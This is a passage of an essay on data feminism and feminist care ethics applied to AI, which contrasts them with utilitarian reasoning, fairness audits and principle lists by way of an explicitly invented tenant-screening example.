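The next principle is to elevate emotion and embodiment. Feminist philosophers have argued that Western science associates reason with men and emotion with women, and ranks reason higher. D'Ignazio and Klein want analysts to treat people's physical and emotional experience as a source of knowledge, and to consider presentations that do more than convey information visually. In lecture slides that share the book's title, D'Ignazio (2020) illustrates this with a 2018 fashion show of khangas, the printed cloths worn in East Africa, by a project called DataZetu ("our data" in Swahili).

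Joy Buolamwini's work on facial recognition better shows what experience can contribute. She knew where to look for errors because the software had failed on her own face, and she then measured them across groups to find out how widespread the fault was. A moving presentation still needs such measurements, since a misleading one can also move people.

When a team chooses its categories, it should rethink binaries and hierarchies. In feminist thought, a division into two often hides a ranking, as the division between men and women has done. One of the book's examples comes from the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, who studied how people describe images. They write "green bananas" but rarely "yellow bananas", because they expect bananas to be yellow. Similarly, they write "woman doctor" but not "man doctor". Software that learns from such descriptions may treat doctors as men by default.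 Mitchell and her colleagues worked on systems that infer what people leave unsaid. An analyst can look for these defaults in any set of labels. How to record sex and gender is more contested.

Embracing pluralism means combining many people's knowledge and giving priority to those with local, Indigenous or first-hand knowledge of the problem. D'Ignazio and Klein draw here on the philosopher Sandra Harding, who argued that research becomes more objective when it takes marginalised people's positions into account. The principle matters most at the design stage. D'Ignazio and Klein later praised a study by Maria Antoniak and her colleagues of a possible chatbot for pregnant people. Before building anything, the researchers asked pregnant people and health-care providers what they hoped for and feared, and drew up a set of values for any future system.

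Pooling knowledge conflicts with giving some of it priority when the contributors disagree. Pregnant women know best whether a clinic dismissed their pain, but they have no special knowledge of how often a drug causes birth defects. A chatbot that gave their impressions priority on that question would be dangerous. The principle works better if whose knowledge gets priority depends on the question.

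Considering context means finding out, before any analysis, who recorded the data and under what conditions. D'Ignazio and Klein apply Haraway's idea of situated knowledge to data, which they hold are products of unequal social relations. In her slides, D'Ignazio gives the example of three journalism students at Emerson College who in 2016 investigated what American colleges' figures on sexual assault leave out. The Clery Act, a federal law, requires colleges to publish the number of crimes reported on campus. A low number may mean that a campus is safe, or that students do not trust the college enough to report an assault. Someone who used these figures to rank colleges by safety could reward those that discourage reports.

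The last principle, to make labour visible, extends a long feminist effort to win recognition for work that others take for granted, such as housework. At Langley, for example, the women who did the calculations, known as "computers", had training in mathematics, but the centre treated them as unskilled temporary staff and most of the engineers never learned their names. A data team can credit everyone who collected, labelled and cleaned its data, and budget for their work from the start. D'Ignazio and Klein applied the principle themselves by thanking the people who looked after their children while they wrote.

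*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops on data annotation (labelling examples for AI systems) that aimed to acknowledge the intellectual, emotional and physical effort involved. This recognition is welcome, but it costs employers almost nothing, and annotators who are credited for their work may still earn too little.

### From missing people to corporate control

*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) kept the book's seven principles but changed its account of what goes wrong. In 2020 they had discussed power in data science mainly in terms of under-representation, with too few women and members of other marginalised groups working in the field, choosing its questions or appearing in its data. By 2024 they thought companies had almost completely captured AI research, so examining power had to include examining money. They drew on the idea of "racial capitalism", associated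 with the political theorist Cedric Robinson, which holds that markets depend on social hierarchies that let some groups profit from the labour of others. They also called AI models "status quo machines", a factual claim that needs separate testing.

Klein and D'Ignazio use tenant screening as an example. A landlord can learn almost everything about an applicant, but the applicant has no comparable way to find out whether the landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. Klein and D'Ignazio would build systems that work for tenants, which hiring a more diverse team at a company like SafeRent would not achieve. Their emphasis on a system's purpose over its team's diversity fits the results of Cowgill and colleagues' programming experiment.

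The new analysis makes the principles harder to follow. D'Ignazio and Klein wanted the book to give data scientists "concrete steps to action", and a single analyst can look for missing data or credit an annotator. But many of the 2024 remedies are more than any one employee can carry out, including regulation, unions, publicly funded AI, and bodies such as the Worker Info Exchange, which pools ride-share drivers' data so that the drivers can question the companies they work for.

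Profit may also explain less than Klein and D'Ignazio suggest, because a government agency can misuse data without making money from it. Their own short history of computing gives a large role to the American military, which paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

The same paper proposes two further principles, whose wording is not final. One concerns the environment and draws on ecofeminism, which links environmental damage to other forms of oppression, and on the Latin American Indigenous idea of *cuerpo-territorio*, which treats body and land as one system. Klein and D'Ignazio argue that people in the Global South suffer most from climate change while contributing far less to emissions, and that AI will probably make this worse. They report that an average Meta data centre uses as much electricity as 150,000 homes. That figure shows the scale of the demand but doesn't measure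 who bears the burden, which is the feminist part of the claim. A team that took the proposal seriously would have to estimate how much energy and water a model would use before training it, and find out whose supply it would draw on.

Consent is the other proposed addition. Feminists have long worked on consent because of sexual violence. Klein and D'Ignazio cite a 2016 formula from Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, which says consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They apply the idea to pornographic deepfakes, which use women's images without permission, and to the photographs, artwork and blog posts that companies collect to train AI. Few people who posted a family photograph ten years ago gave informed or specific consent to such use. Making consent reversible is even harder, because deleting the photograph from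 a dataset does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

Other feminists object that consent puts too much weight on the individual's decision. Klein and D'Ignazio accept much of this criticism and suggest collective or "interdependent" forms of consent instead. These would suit data that reveal something about a whole family or neighbourhood, but someone would have to decide who may consent on the group's behalf and what happens to members who refuse.

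### Starting from care

Another strand of feminist data ethics begins with what people owe to those who depend on them. *The Capacity to Care* (2026) summarises the care ethics that the political theorist Joan Tronto developed, at first with Berenice Fisher. Tronto and Fisher defined care as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. On this view, care is a practice that requires more than good intentions. Someone has to notice a need, take responsibility for it, meet it competently, and then find out from the recipient whether the care helped. A company that discovers that its software fails some applicants and publishes an apology has completed only the first of these steps. Tronto later added "caring with", which requires that both givers and receivers can help decide what care to provide.

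In *feminist data studies*, Leurs proposed bringing care and postcolonial thought into social research with digital data, while admitting that this would not solve all of that research's problems. In 2021 Joanne Gray and Alice Witt applied the idea to machine learning. According to *Caring Trouble and Musical AI* (2023), they argued that vague definitions of AI ethics make it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility, which subtly reinforces the power imbalance between men and women.

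Gray and Witt recommended five interventions. The industry should widen participation in machine learning, and practitioners should examine how their own position affects their work. Teams should keep the people in the data at the centre of every stage, and adopt measures for transparency and accountability. Everyone in the machine-learning economy should share the responsibility for care fairly. Most of this overlaps with data feminism or ordinary responsible AI. The demand to share responsibility is more distinctive, because organisations often leave care to a few people, many of them women, who get little time or credit for it. Sharing it would mean that investors and managers also had to answer for harm, instead of leaving that to an ethics officer.

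*Caring Trouble and Musical AI* applies the five interventions to Holly+, an AI model of the musician Holly Herndon's voice that other people can use to make music. Herndon offered her own voice, so the usual complaint about taking an artist's work without permission does not apply to her, and a critic can ask what else care might require.

*Algorithmic injustice* (2021), by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, also starts from relationships, but draws less on Gilligan's tradition than on Black feminist thought, the African philosophy of ubuntu and a branch of cognitive science which holds that people create knowledge by engaging with one another. Birhane contrasts this relational outlook with a "rational" one, in which a detached observer looks for timeless truths. She traces the rational outlook through Newton and Descartes back to Plato, and thinks data science has inherited it, including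 the tendency to treat every social question as a problem with a technical solution.

Relational ethics is therefore a set of habits rather than a checklist. Practitioners would start with the people a system is likely to harm most, and ask what the tool is for before asking whether its training data are representative. They would treat any definition of fairness as open to revision. They would also try to understand a pattern before using it to predict. If a lender's model showed more defaults in one district, the lender would need to know why before charging residents more. Practitioners would also treat classification as an action rather than a neutral description, because sorting people into "employable" and "unemployable" affects their lives.

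Birhane argues that bias is not a deviation from a single correct description of reality. This is persuasive for "employability", which depends heavily on what employers choose to value, but less so for one of her own examples, a study showing that object-detection systems make more errors with dark-skinned pedestrians. That example, like the Indonesian flood maps, involves a matter of fact, in this case whether a pedestrian is there.

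She also holds that the people who suffer most from a system are best placed to recognise its injustice, though she acknowledges that some harms may be invisible "to designers and communities alike". Hartsock's standpoint theory makes a similar claim. In both cases, it makes sense to start with the people affected, but someone still has to check what they notice against a wider sample.

Other researchers have tried to make care easier to practise. *Frameworking for a Community-led Feminist Ethics* (Henriques, Nicolau and Montague, 2024) criticises computing research ethics for relying on fixed rules about machines and principles borrowed from bioethics. It proposes a continuing, community-led process that combines care with standpoint theory and intersectionality. *A Feminist Care Ethics Toolkit for Community-Based Design* (Henriques, Carter and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit refined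 in workshops with people who do community-based work inside and outside universities. The researchers report that the toolkit encouraged ethical reflection and gave participants a meaningful experience. Learning whether teams make different decisions after using it would require a longer study of real projects.

### Where care and structural power pull apart

Care and the analysis of structural power often lead to the same advice, such as treating annotators well. They diverge when helping one person leaves an unfair arrangement in place. Champine's chart showed a pattern that affected women across Langley, but D'Ignazio and Klein report one promotion as the result. In terms of care, Champine did right by a colleague who had asked her for help. Someone concerned with structural power would also want to know what happened to the other women in the chart, and whether the centre changed how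 it promoted people. Care ethics allows people to favour those they know, but that kind of loyalty also helps keep outsiders out of many professions.

The two approaches also treat conflict differently. Care theorists usually want to keep relationships going, as Gilligan's Amy did when she hoped to persuade the druggist. But some relationships are bad for one side, and it may be best to end or challenge them. Louis won changes to SafeRent's scoring by suing the company. Care can make people reluctant to act this way. For example, a researcher who has grown close to a charity's staff may hesitate to publish data showing that it fails its clients.

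D'Ignazio and Klein soften the conflict with "co-liberation", the belief that oppressive systems harm everyone, including the people they favour. They also say that the present order benefits them, as white professors, at other people's expense. Both can be true, since people can gain overall and still lose something. But a landlord who profits from an unfair scoring system may correctly conclude that he gains more than he loses. Appeals to shared liberation are unlikely to change his mind, though a law or a rent strike might.

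Institutions can also easily absorb care that lacks structural analysis. Miramontes Forattini and Connolly, in *Bridging Ethics and Institutions*, list the usual criticisms that care ethics is vague, can imply that caring comes naturally to women, and can leave people dependent on their carers. They worry most that technology organisations adopt the language of care but drop its criticism of institutions, so that care becomes an optional extra in product design. They want changes in pay, career structures and leadership to accompany changes in design. Futuress' *Does Design Care* similarly asks whether "care" has become a buzzword because businesses have found a way to profit from it.

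Care remains a minority approach. Miramontes Forattini and Connolly reviewed 308 papers on technology design from 2010 to 2023 and found that 13% used care ethics, while 46.6% used utilitarianism. They included only papers with a recognisable ethical framework, so these shares do not describe technology design as a whole, much of which probably uses no explicit ethical theory.

Tronto's "caring with" is the strongest link between the two approaches because it gives people who receive care a say in what they receive. Freire similarly demanded that education be made with oppressed people, and both ideas are difficult to put into practice when the people involved cannot agree.

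### How readers received the book

Reviewers mostly liked *Data Feminism* but disagreed about whom it was for. Birhane, in *An antidote to the orthodoxy*, praised its accessible examples and its attention to justice, whereas much writing on AI ethics goes no further than better fairness metrics. She thought that statisticians and computer scientists would find it ground-breaking, but that readers who knew Black feminist studies would already know the ideas behind it. A review in American Scientist noted the book's deliberately broad definition of data, which D'Ignazio and Klein use to challenge the gatekeeping that has kept some people's work from counting as science.

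In *Doing the Work* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020), Elizabeth Garbee, who teaches middle-school mathematics, admired the book's honesty about its authors' privileges. But she was much like them, an upper-middle-class white woman who already agreed, and she wondered whether she liked these admissions because they eased her own guilt. She could imagine the book in a graduate sociology class, but not being picked up by someone browsing in a bookshop. She wrote that it would convince none of the sceptics she knew, even if they could be persuaded to read it. She thought patient conversations with someone they loved, or their own experience of oppression, might do more to change their minds.

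The book's discussion of PredPol, a program Los Angeles used to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol, supports her doubts. PredPol relied on records of past crime. D'Ignazio and Klein argue that police had always watched Black and other minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the records reflected racist policing and the predictions repeated it. Other critics wanted the software opened to inspection, but D'Ignazio and Klein ask whether it should exist at all, and answer "a resounding no". Readers who share their view of American policing will probably agree, but a sceptic would want to know how officers would choose where to patrol without the software, and whether their choices would be fairer. D'Ignazio and Klein do not make that comparison in the book's introduction, where the example appears.

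D'Ignazio and Klein had already answered some of these criticisms. They wrote that the book was for everyone, including professionals who make decisions with data and communities that want to resist or use the data around them. They acknowledged that they drew heavily on Black feminists, and asked readers who found their own perspectives missing to treat the gaps as openings for conversation. Before publication, they had also posted a draft online, which dozens of people commented on. In the interview *Feminist Data Practices* (2021), D'Ignazio agreed that many scholars had already shown how algorithms reproduce racism and sexism, but said she and Klein had felt there was something to add. They later described this as feminism's attention to the root causes of inequality.

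None of this gives a sceptic a reason to accept the book's starting point, but people who do accept it have applied its principles in many ways. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between community organisations and AI researchers, uses them as its framework and lists earlier applications to charities' data, open data for disaster relief, American COVID-19 figures and textile design. The researchers chose the framework themselves in all these cases, so the list is better evidence that the principles are usable than that they can persuade sceptics.

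## How do these approaches differ from utilitarian reasoning and from lists of principles?

Almost any ethical approach could find fault with how a tenant score affected Mary Louis. A utilitarian could point to the extra $200 a month she paid, an auditor to the gap in scores between racial groups, and a data feminist to the managers' refusal to hear an appeal. Her case therefore doesn't show clearly where the approaches disagree. The simpler example below makes the differences easier to see because we can change its facts one at a time. The example and its figures are invented.

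### A constructed city

Each year 10,000 people apply for apartments in the city, 6,000 of them white and 4,000 Black. There are enough apartments for everyone, and until now the landlords have accepted all applicants. One white tenant in ten and one Black tenant in five eventually stops paying and loses the apartment. The rates differ because Black families in the city have less savings to live on when someone loses a job. The landlords then buy a screening model and turn away every applicant it marks as a risk.

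| | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Would pay reliably | 5,400 | 3,200 | 8,600 |
| Would pay, but rejected | 540 (10%) | 320 (10%) | 860 |
| Would stop paying | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Would stop paying, and rejected | 360 (60%) | 480 (60%) | 840 |
| All rejected | 900 (15%) | 800 (20%) | 1,700 |

A tenant who stops paying costs the landlord $5,000 in court fees, repairs and empty weeks. Unpaid rent does not count towards the city's total, because the tenant keeps what the landlord loses. A rejected applicant has to rent a room by the week, a loss they value at $2,000.

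Without the model, 1,400 tenants stop paying and the city loses $7 million a year. With it, 560 stop paying, which costs $2.8 million, and 1,700 rejections cost another $3.4 million, for a total of $6.2 million. The model leaves the city $800,000 a year better off, and a utilitarian who treated every dollar as an equal amount of welfare would approve of it.

### Testing the model for fairness

The vendor has promised that its model is fair. An auditor tests this by comparing error rates across racial groups, a common way to make the principle of fairness precise. The model passes because, in each group, it wrongly rejects 10% of reliable payers and wrongly accepts 40% of the people who will stop paying.

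The model still rejects Black applicants more often, and a different test would have given a different result. Of the rejected white applicants, 60% would have paid, compared with 40% of the rejected Black applicants. An auditor who wanted a rejection to be equally reliable for everyone would conclude that the model was unfair to white people. When two groups default at different rates, no useful model that sometimes rejects reliable payers can pass both tests. Someone has to decide which test counts as fairness.

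*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) identifies three limits of the leading definitions of fairness. The definitions allow any inequality that "merit" can justify, cover only differences in treatment within the algorithm, and leave out inequality within each group. In the constructed city, merit means the ability to keep paying, which depends on savings that Black families lack for historical reasons. The auditor's test treats that gap only as a fact about applicants, without accounting for its historical causes.

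Equalising error rates between groups can also make people worse off. If the model had wrongly rejected 12% of reliable Black payers and 10% of reliable white payers, the vendor could have equalised the rates by rejecting another 108 reliable white payers, without helping any Black applicant. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. This is a strong utilitarian argument against applying a principle of equality mechanically.

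A more basic problem for the auditor is that real landlords never learn how a rejected applicant would have behaved. The table includes 860 people who would have paid if a landlord had accepted them, but we know this only because the example is invented. A sound audit would need records from before the model was used, or landlords willing to accept some applicants regardless of their scores.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He would judge the algorithm in its organisational and political setting. For example, if landlords used software to score rental applicants but ignored bad scores for applicants they liked, an auditor could learn little from equal error rates about who got an apartment.

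### Who chose the purpose?

An emancipatory data scientist would begin with the decision to buy the model. The landlords chose its purpose, which was to reduce their own losses. The vendor holds the data and the formula. Rejected applicants learn only the outcome, and no applicant can look up whether a landlord keeps deposits without cause or leaves the heating broken. Klein and D'Ignazio described this imbalance in real tenant screening. The data scientist would reject the model, even though it saves the city money and passes the auditor's test, because it gives landlords more control over applicants and gives applicants nothing comparable.

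In real cases, it can be hard to say who has the power. The plaintiffs who sued SafeRent alleged that the company did not tell landlords how it reached a score, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented them. If so, the landlords were also relying on a number they could not examine. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar problem with CrimSAFE, a product that screened rental applicants using criminal records, sometimes including charges that prosecutors had dropped. Landlords, the software company and data brokers each controlled part of the process, so a rejected applicant could struggle to find anyone accountable for the result.

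Companies can use this division of responsibility as a defence, as SafeRent did in court. Fortune (2024) reported that the US Department of Justice filed a statement supporting the view that SafeRent could still be liable because its score affected access to housing. A power analysis that named only the landlords would have missed SafeRent, the company Louis sued.

All three approaches would condemn a worse version of the constructed model. Suppose the vendor confuses people who share a surname, and as a result landlords reject another 500 reliable Black applicants. The city's losses rise to $7.2 million, more than without any model. Landlords now wrongly reject about 26% of reliable Black payers, against 10% of reliable white ones, and the victims cannot see or correct the mistake. The approaches also agree that an obvious remedy is a right to inspect and correct one's record, which would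 reduce the losses and the errors and give applicants some control. Much practical work on data ethics is of this kind, so people who disagree about theory can often work together.

The approaches reach different conclusions when the model works as its buyers intended. The crude utilitarian total and the auditor's test against principles both favour the original model, while the analysis of power counts against it. Supporters of utilitarianism and of principles both have further arguments, however.

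### What a total can hide

A familiar objection to utilitarianism is that adding up gains and losses can hide domination. The $800,000 saving is a $4.2 million gain for landlords minus a $3.4 million loss for rejected applicants. The total would be the same if a public agency ran the screening and heard appeals, or if the landlords passed a secret blacklist among themselves. It therefore leaves out a large difference between these arrangements for anyone who objects to unaccountable power.

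Utilitarians can answer part of this objection by pointing out that an extra dollar usually matters more to someone who has fewer of them, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Suppose rejected applicants earn half as much as landlords. On a standard assumption, each dollar then matters twice as much to them, so their loss is equivalent to $6.8 million in landlords' money. That exceeds the landlords' gain by $2.6 million, so the utilitarian should now oppose the model. The utilitarian should also oppose it under weaker assumptions, as long as a dollar matters over about a quarter more to a rejected applicant than to a landlord.

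Another reply gives extra weight to the worst off. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) presents a family of formulas that range from the sum of everyone's welfare to the welfare of the least advantaged, whom the philosopher John Rawls put first. A designer near the Rawlsian end would look mainly at the poorest rejected applicants and would probably turn the model down. This departs from standard utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, but it still judges a system by how well people's lives go. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) recommends that method for the whole field, partly because it lets policymakers build different social policies into an algorithm.

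Under these replies, someone is still in charge of the formula. Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, ask who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective function, the quantity it is designed to maximize or minimize. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects that choice to the ownership and control of data. The landlords in the constructed city had no reason to give tenants' losses any weight, let alone double weight.

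Control of information matters too. The calculations so far have left out what an eviction costs the tenant. If it costs $3,000, the model spares 840 people that loss by keeping them out of apartments they could not afford. With tenants' dollars still counting double, the model now produces a net gain of about $2.4 million. The result therefore depends on how badly eviction hurts people, and in this city the landlords and the vendor hold most of the records, so even someone who cares only about total welfare has a reason to want tenants to gather their own evidence.

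A further objection is that utilitarians take people's present preferences as given. People who have lived in bad housing for years may come to expect nothing better. If they valued the loss of a decent apartment at $1,000 instead of $2,000, the model's original benefit would rise from $800,000 to $2.5 million, so the model would look better the more hardship had lowered their expectations. Many utilitarians avoid this by measuring health, security or the preferences people would have if they were well informed. This is a good reply, but it gives experts more say over what is good for tenants, which an emancipatory data scientist would dislike.

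Institutions can escape scrutiny in the same way. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, describes the engineers who retimed traffic signals in American cities in the 1920s. They believed that efficient traffic benefited everybody, and by keeping cars moving they helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong. Their calculations may have been correct, but they assumed that streets were for getting somewhere quickly.

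### Green on "social good"

Green, who trained as a data scientist, makes a related complaint about projects that promise "data for social good". He found no definition of the phrase in the major dictionaries. A financial education website defined it as "something that benefits the largest number of people in the largest possible way", which resembles a utilitarian slogan and is just as hard to apply. In the constructed city, dropping the model would probably benefit more people, since rejected applicants are likely to outnumber landlords, but keeping it would produce the larger benefit in dollars.

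Without a definition of "social good", projects with opposite aims can share the label. Green notes that some of these projects try to hold police to account and others help police to classify crimes. A centre at the University of Southern California introduced one project by discussing terrorist organisations and then published a paper on classifying gang crimes in Los Angeles. The paper relied on police gang data that Green calls notoriously biased, and people living under gang policing might not have called the work good.

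Green concludes that data scientists cannot avoid politics by staying neutral. If they accept existing definitions of crime, or of a risky tenant, they help keep current arrangements in place. His account of what neutrality does is persuasive, but it does not show that the current arrangements are bad. His complaint about vagueness applies less to philosophical utilitarians, who say exactly what they want to maximise, than to data scientists who borrow their language.

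Green's more important argument is about which options people compare. He borrows a distinction from the social philosopher André Gorz. A "reformist" reform improves a system by the system's own standards, whereas a "non-reformist" reform starts from what people need and changes the system to meet those needs. American courts often require defendants to pay cash bail or wait for trial in jail. Many reformers, including data scientists, proposed replacing bail with algorithms that predict who will miss a court date or be arrested again. Others wanted to end cash bail and pretrial detention altogether. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted the algorithms, withdrew its support. Green thinks the two camps disagreed about whether a just society would jail people before trial, a question that no measure of accuracy could settle.

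He compares the field's habits to a "greedy" algorithm, which always takes the best next step and can get stuck at a modest improvement when a much larger one is possible. The comparison is apt, but it assumes that reformers can tell what the larger improvement would be. When they can't, small steps have the advantage that people can reverse them.

In the constructed city, the landlords compared using the model with doing nothing. Suppose the city could instead lend a month's rent to tenants who lose their jobs. If this prevented half of the defaults and cost $1 million a year to run, total losses would fall to $4.5 million, and nobody would face rejection. These figures are imaginary and do not show that such funds work, but given them, a utilitarian would prefer the fund to the model. Green's argument is therefore compatible with utilitarianism, provided that the calculation includes options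 beyond those the landlords chose.

Utilitarians can also value sharing power for its effects, on the grounds that it tends to produce better decisions and makes abuse harder. Tenants with a say in the decision, for example, might have proposed the loan fund, noticed the surname errors or warned about the cost of eviction.

### Principles and ethics-washing

Critics usually say that lists of principles are vague, lack enforcement and give companies an excuse to resist regulation. The conflict between the two tests of fairness, discussed earlier, illustrates the vagueness. Green quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who says that high-level principles "hide deep political and normative disagreement". A landlord and a tenants' union can both sign a statement in favour of fairness because each has a different test in mind.

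Green cites a small experiment in which reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, had no effect on software engineers' decisions. Reading a document once is a weak intervention, so this does not show that codes are useless in general. Doctors' codes probably work better because a doctor who breaks them can lose the right to practise. Data scientists need no licence and face no similar penalty.

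Ethics-washing is the use of ethical language to avoid binding rules. Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021), in *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, discuss the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner's concern that ethics could become an easy alternative to government regulation. They note that Google dissolved an ethics board about a week after setting it up and later announced that it would sell ethics advice. They also cite evidence that industry lobbying influenced the principles written by the European Union's expert group on AI.

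A company can engage in ethics-washing without lying. The vendor in the constructed city could publish its equal error rates, truthfully describe the model as fair, and use that description to oppose a law giving tenants a right of appeal. An observer would have to know about the lobbying as well as the model to recognise this as ethics-washing.

Daly and colleagues also criticise the substance of the usual lists. Principles such as privacy, fairness and accountability are popular partly because engineers can turn them into technical tasks. A system can satisfy them while the organisation using it behaves badly. Making principles legally binding does not guarantee a better result. In the United States, a 2019 executive order on AI bound federal agencies, and the policy that followed directed them to reduce regulatory barriers. Daly and colleagues call this "law washing".

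Both they and Green distinguish these complaints from objections to ethics as a subject. Daly and colleagues warn against "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss moral reasoning because companies have misused the word "ethics". Most of the evidence against lists of principles concerns voluntary ones. A list is still useful to a regulator who can investigate and impose fines, or to a tenant who can quote it in court.

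### Why subgroup error rates are not an intersectional analysis

The auditor in the constructed city compared only racial groups. If half of the reliable payers of each race are women, the model could wrongly reject 15% of the Black women, about 13% of the white men, about 7% of the white women and 5% of the Black men. The wrongful rejection rate would still be 10% for each race and each sex. The General Motors court also missed differences between groups defined by both race and sex. Computer scientists call this problem "fairness gerrymandering", as *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) notes.

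If the vendor fixed the problem and brought the rate to 10% in all four groups, many researchers would call the result intersectional fairness. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, think this mistakes a small part of intersectionality for the whole. They draw on three criticisms by the philosopher Youjin Kong.

Kong first argues that focusing on race and gender as attributes of people draws attention away from racism and sexism. The audit records that an applicant is a Black woman, but not that employers paid her less or that a previous landlord evicted her for complaining, either of which could explain her credit file.

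She also objects that the choice of subgroups becomes arbitrary. Adding disability, voucher use and citizenship to race and sex produces 32 groups, some of them tiny. In a group of 20 reliable payers, one more rejection raises the error rate from 10% to 15%, so the auditor could not tell discrimination from chance. An analysis of how oppression works in this housing market would give the auditor a reason to examine some combinations before others.

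Finally, she argues that fairness involves more than how a system distributes its errors. Vethman and colleagues ask whether a Black woman who has suffered racial profiling would care that errors were more equal if she had little chance to contest them. In a scandal exposed in 2019, the Dutch authorities wrongly pursued 26,000 families for childcare benefit fraud, and people with dual nationality suffered disproportionately. Equal error rates might have spread the false accusations more evenly, but they would not have made them any easier for families to contest.

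Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of facial analysis is the usual model for subgroup testing. Vethman and colleagues point out that the study began with the technology's social setting and treated accountability as more than a technical report. Later researchers often copied its measurement but left out the social setting and the broader view of accountability.

To help practitioners, Vethman and colleagues searched 268 conference papers that mentioned intersectionality and found 63 that used it in the broader sense. They drew 206 recommendations from these and grouped them into five themes: working with other disciplines, reflecting on the team's own position, sharing ownership with affected communities, analysing power, and questioning the data and metrics. One is to ask the "zero question" of whether AI suits the problem at all. Asking it in the constructed city could have led to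 the loan fund.

They then discussed drafts with 27 people who had worked on AI projects. Some expected their workplaces to limit how far they could question a project's goal or propose a solution that didn't use technology. This suggests that people often lack the authority to act rather than the knowledge. The study did not test whether following the recommendations leads teams to build less harmful systems.

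Subgroup testing remains useful within these limits. It revealed that the city's model wrongly rejected Black women three times as often as Black men. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) found that most of the fairness papers it reviewed reduced intersectionality to subgroup comparisons, but it does not reject such comparisons outright. Researchers can start an intersectional analysis from an unequal error rate, but they then have to explain the inequality and find out what the people affected want done about it.

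### Are the usual principles already about power?

The contrast between principles and power may be less sharp than critics of principles suggest. The philosopher Rosalie Waelen argues that AI ethics already resembles a critical theory in the Frankfurt School's sense, because its usual principles aim at emancipation and empowerment. Transparency lets people understand decisions about them. Privacy is the ability to control information about oneself. Justice and accountability protect people from those who have power over them.

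If Waelen is right, these principles have a common aim, which critics such as Mittelstadt had said they lacked. Practitioners could also find problems missing from their list by asking whose abilities a system increases or reduces. In the constructed city, they would notice that the model gives landlords information about tenants but not the reverse.

The argument works well for privacy and transparency. Waelen concedes that the principles of doing good and avoiding harm are less closely connected to power. The argument is harder to make for trust. Waelen describes a trustworthy relationship as one in which A has power over B and B need not worry that A will abuse it. A tenant with a kind landlord fits this description, but Freire would not have called that tenant free. A principle can therefore concern power without being emancipatory, because it can protect people from the misuse of power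 while leaving others with power over them.

The idea of empowerment can also be stretched too far, since almost anything worth having, including health and money, increases what a person can do. If every benefit counts as empowerment, a utilitarian who wants people to be better off is already pursuing emancipation, and the term no longer distinguishes these approaches from utilitarianism.

The contrast also looks weaker because data feminism is itself a list of seven principles, open to the same criticisms its supporters make of other lists. "Challenge power" is at least as vague as "be fair", and because no authority enforces it, the vendor in the hypothetical city could post it on its website without acting on it. Daly and colleagues, who do not want yet another set of principles, instead offer four "pillars" (community, rights, usability and politics), but these are no easier to enforce.

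The usual lists of principles differ in content from those of data feminists. Jobin and her colleagues compared 84 sets of guidelines and found transparency in most of them but solidarity in only six. A team that followed the usual lists could finish its work without asking who profits from the system, whereas data feminists ask that question first. People using the two approaches are therefore likely to notice different things, though any organisation could remove this difference by adding a line to its guidelines.

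### Mühlhoff's ethics of power

Mühlhoff (2025), a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, doubts in *The Ethics of AI* that adding a line would be enough. He rejects the idea that AI ethics is a branch of applied ethics in which experts apply a general theory to a new product, because he thinks digital technology has already shaped the habits and assumptions people bring to that exercise. He therefore argues that ethicists should begin with critique, asking how an arrangement came to seem natural and who benefits from it, before making moral judgements.

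His main argument is that the worst effects of AI appear across large groups, not in single decisions. Companies use predictions because they are profitable on average, so they can tolerate many mistakes. He describes a world of "large numbers and few reasons", in which demanding a justification for one's own treatment is pointless. The landlords in the constructed city fit this description, since they gain $4.2 million whether or not the 860 wrongly rejected applicants get an explanation. But their reasoning is not utilitarian, because a utilitarian would have to count the tenants' losses, which the landlords can ignore.

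Mühlhoff also argues that predictions can help cause the outcomes they predict. If one in ten of the wrongly rejected applicants falls into debt because rooms rented by the week are expensive, 86 people will have worse records next year, and the model will appear to have been right about them. An auditor who compares error rates at a single moment would miss this.

Individual consent offers little protection, because a company can use data from people who share it to predict things about people who do not. A rental applicant who withholds her job history may still receive a score based on data from thousands of similar tenants. Mühlhoff calls the interest at stake "predictive privacy" and thinks only collective action and regulation can protect it.

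He is scathing about research on bias, which he says can become a free "bug-reporting" service for the companies responsible. This is a fair warning to researchers who never question a system's purpose, but it is too harsh as a general verdict, because correcting the surname error would give 500 people a decent home while the larger argument continued. He also regards talk of AI takeover as a distraction from present harms, a factual claim that needs separate evidence.

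Mühlhoff says he is writing for sympathetic readers and does not expect to win over sceptics by argument. That makes sense for someone trying to build a political movement, but it leaves gaps. His moral judgements rely on values such as privacy, autonomy and responsibility, most of which appear on the lists he criticises, and he gives no method for weighing them against each other. A city council that accepted his analysis would still have to decide whether preventing 840 defaults justified 1,700 rejections.

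### Substance and emphasis

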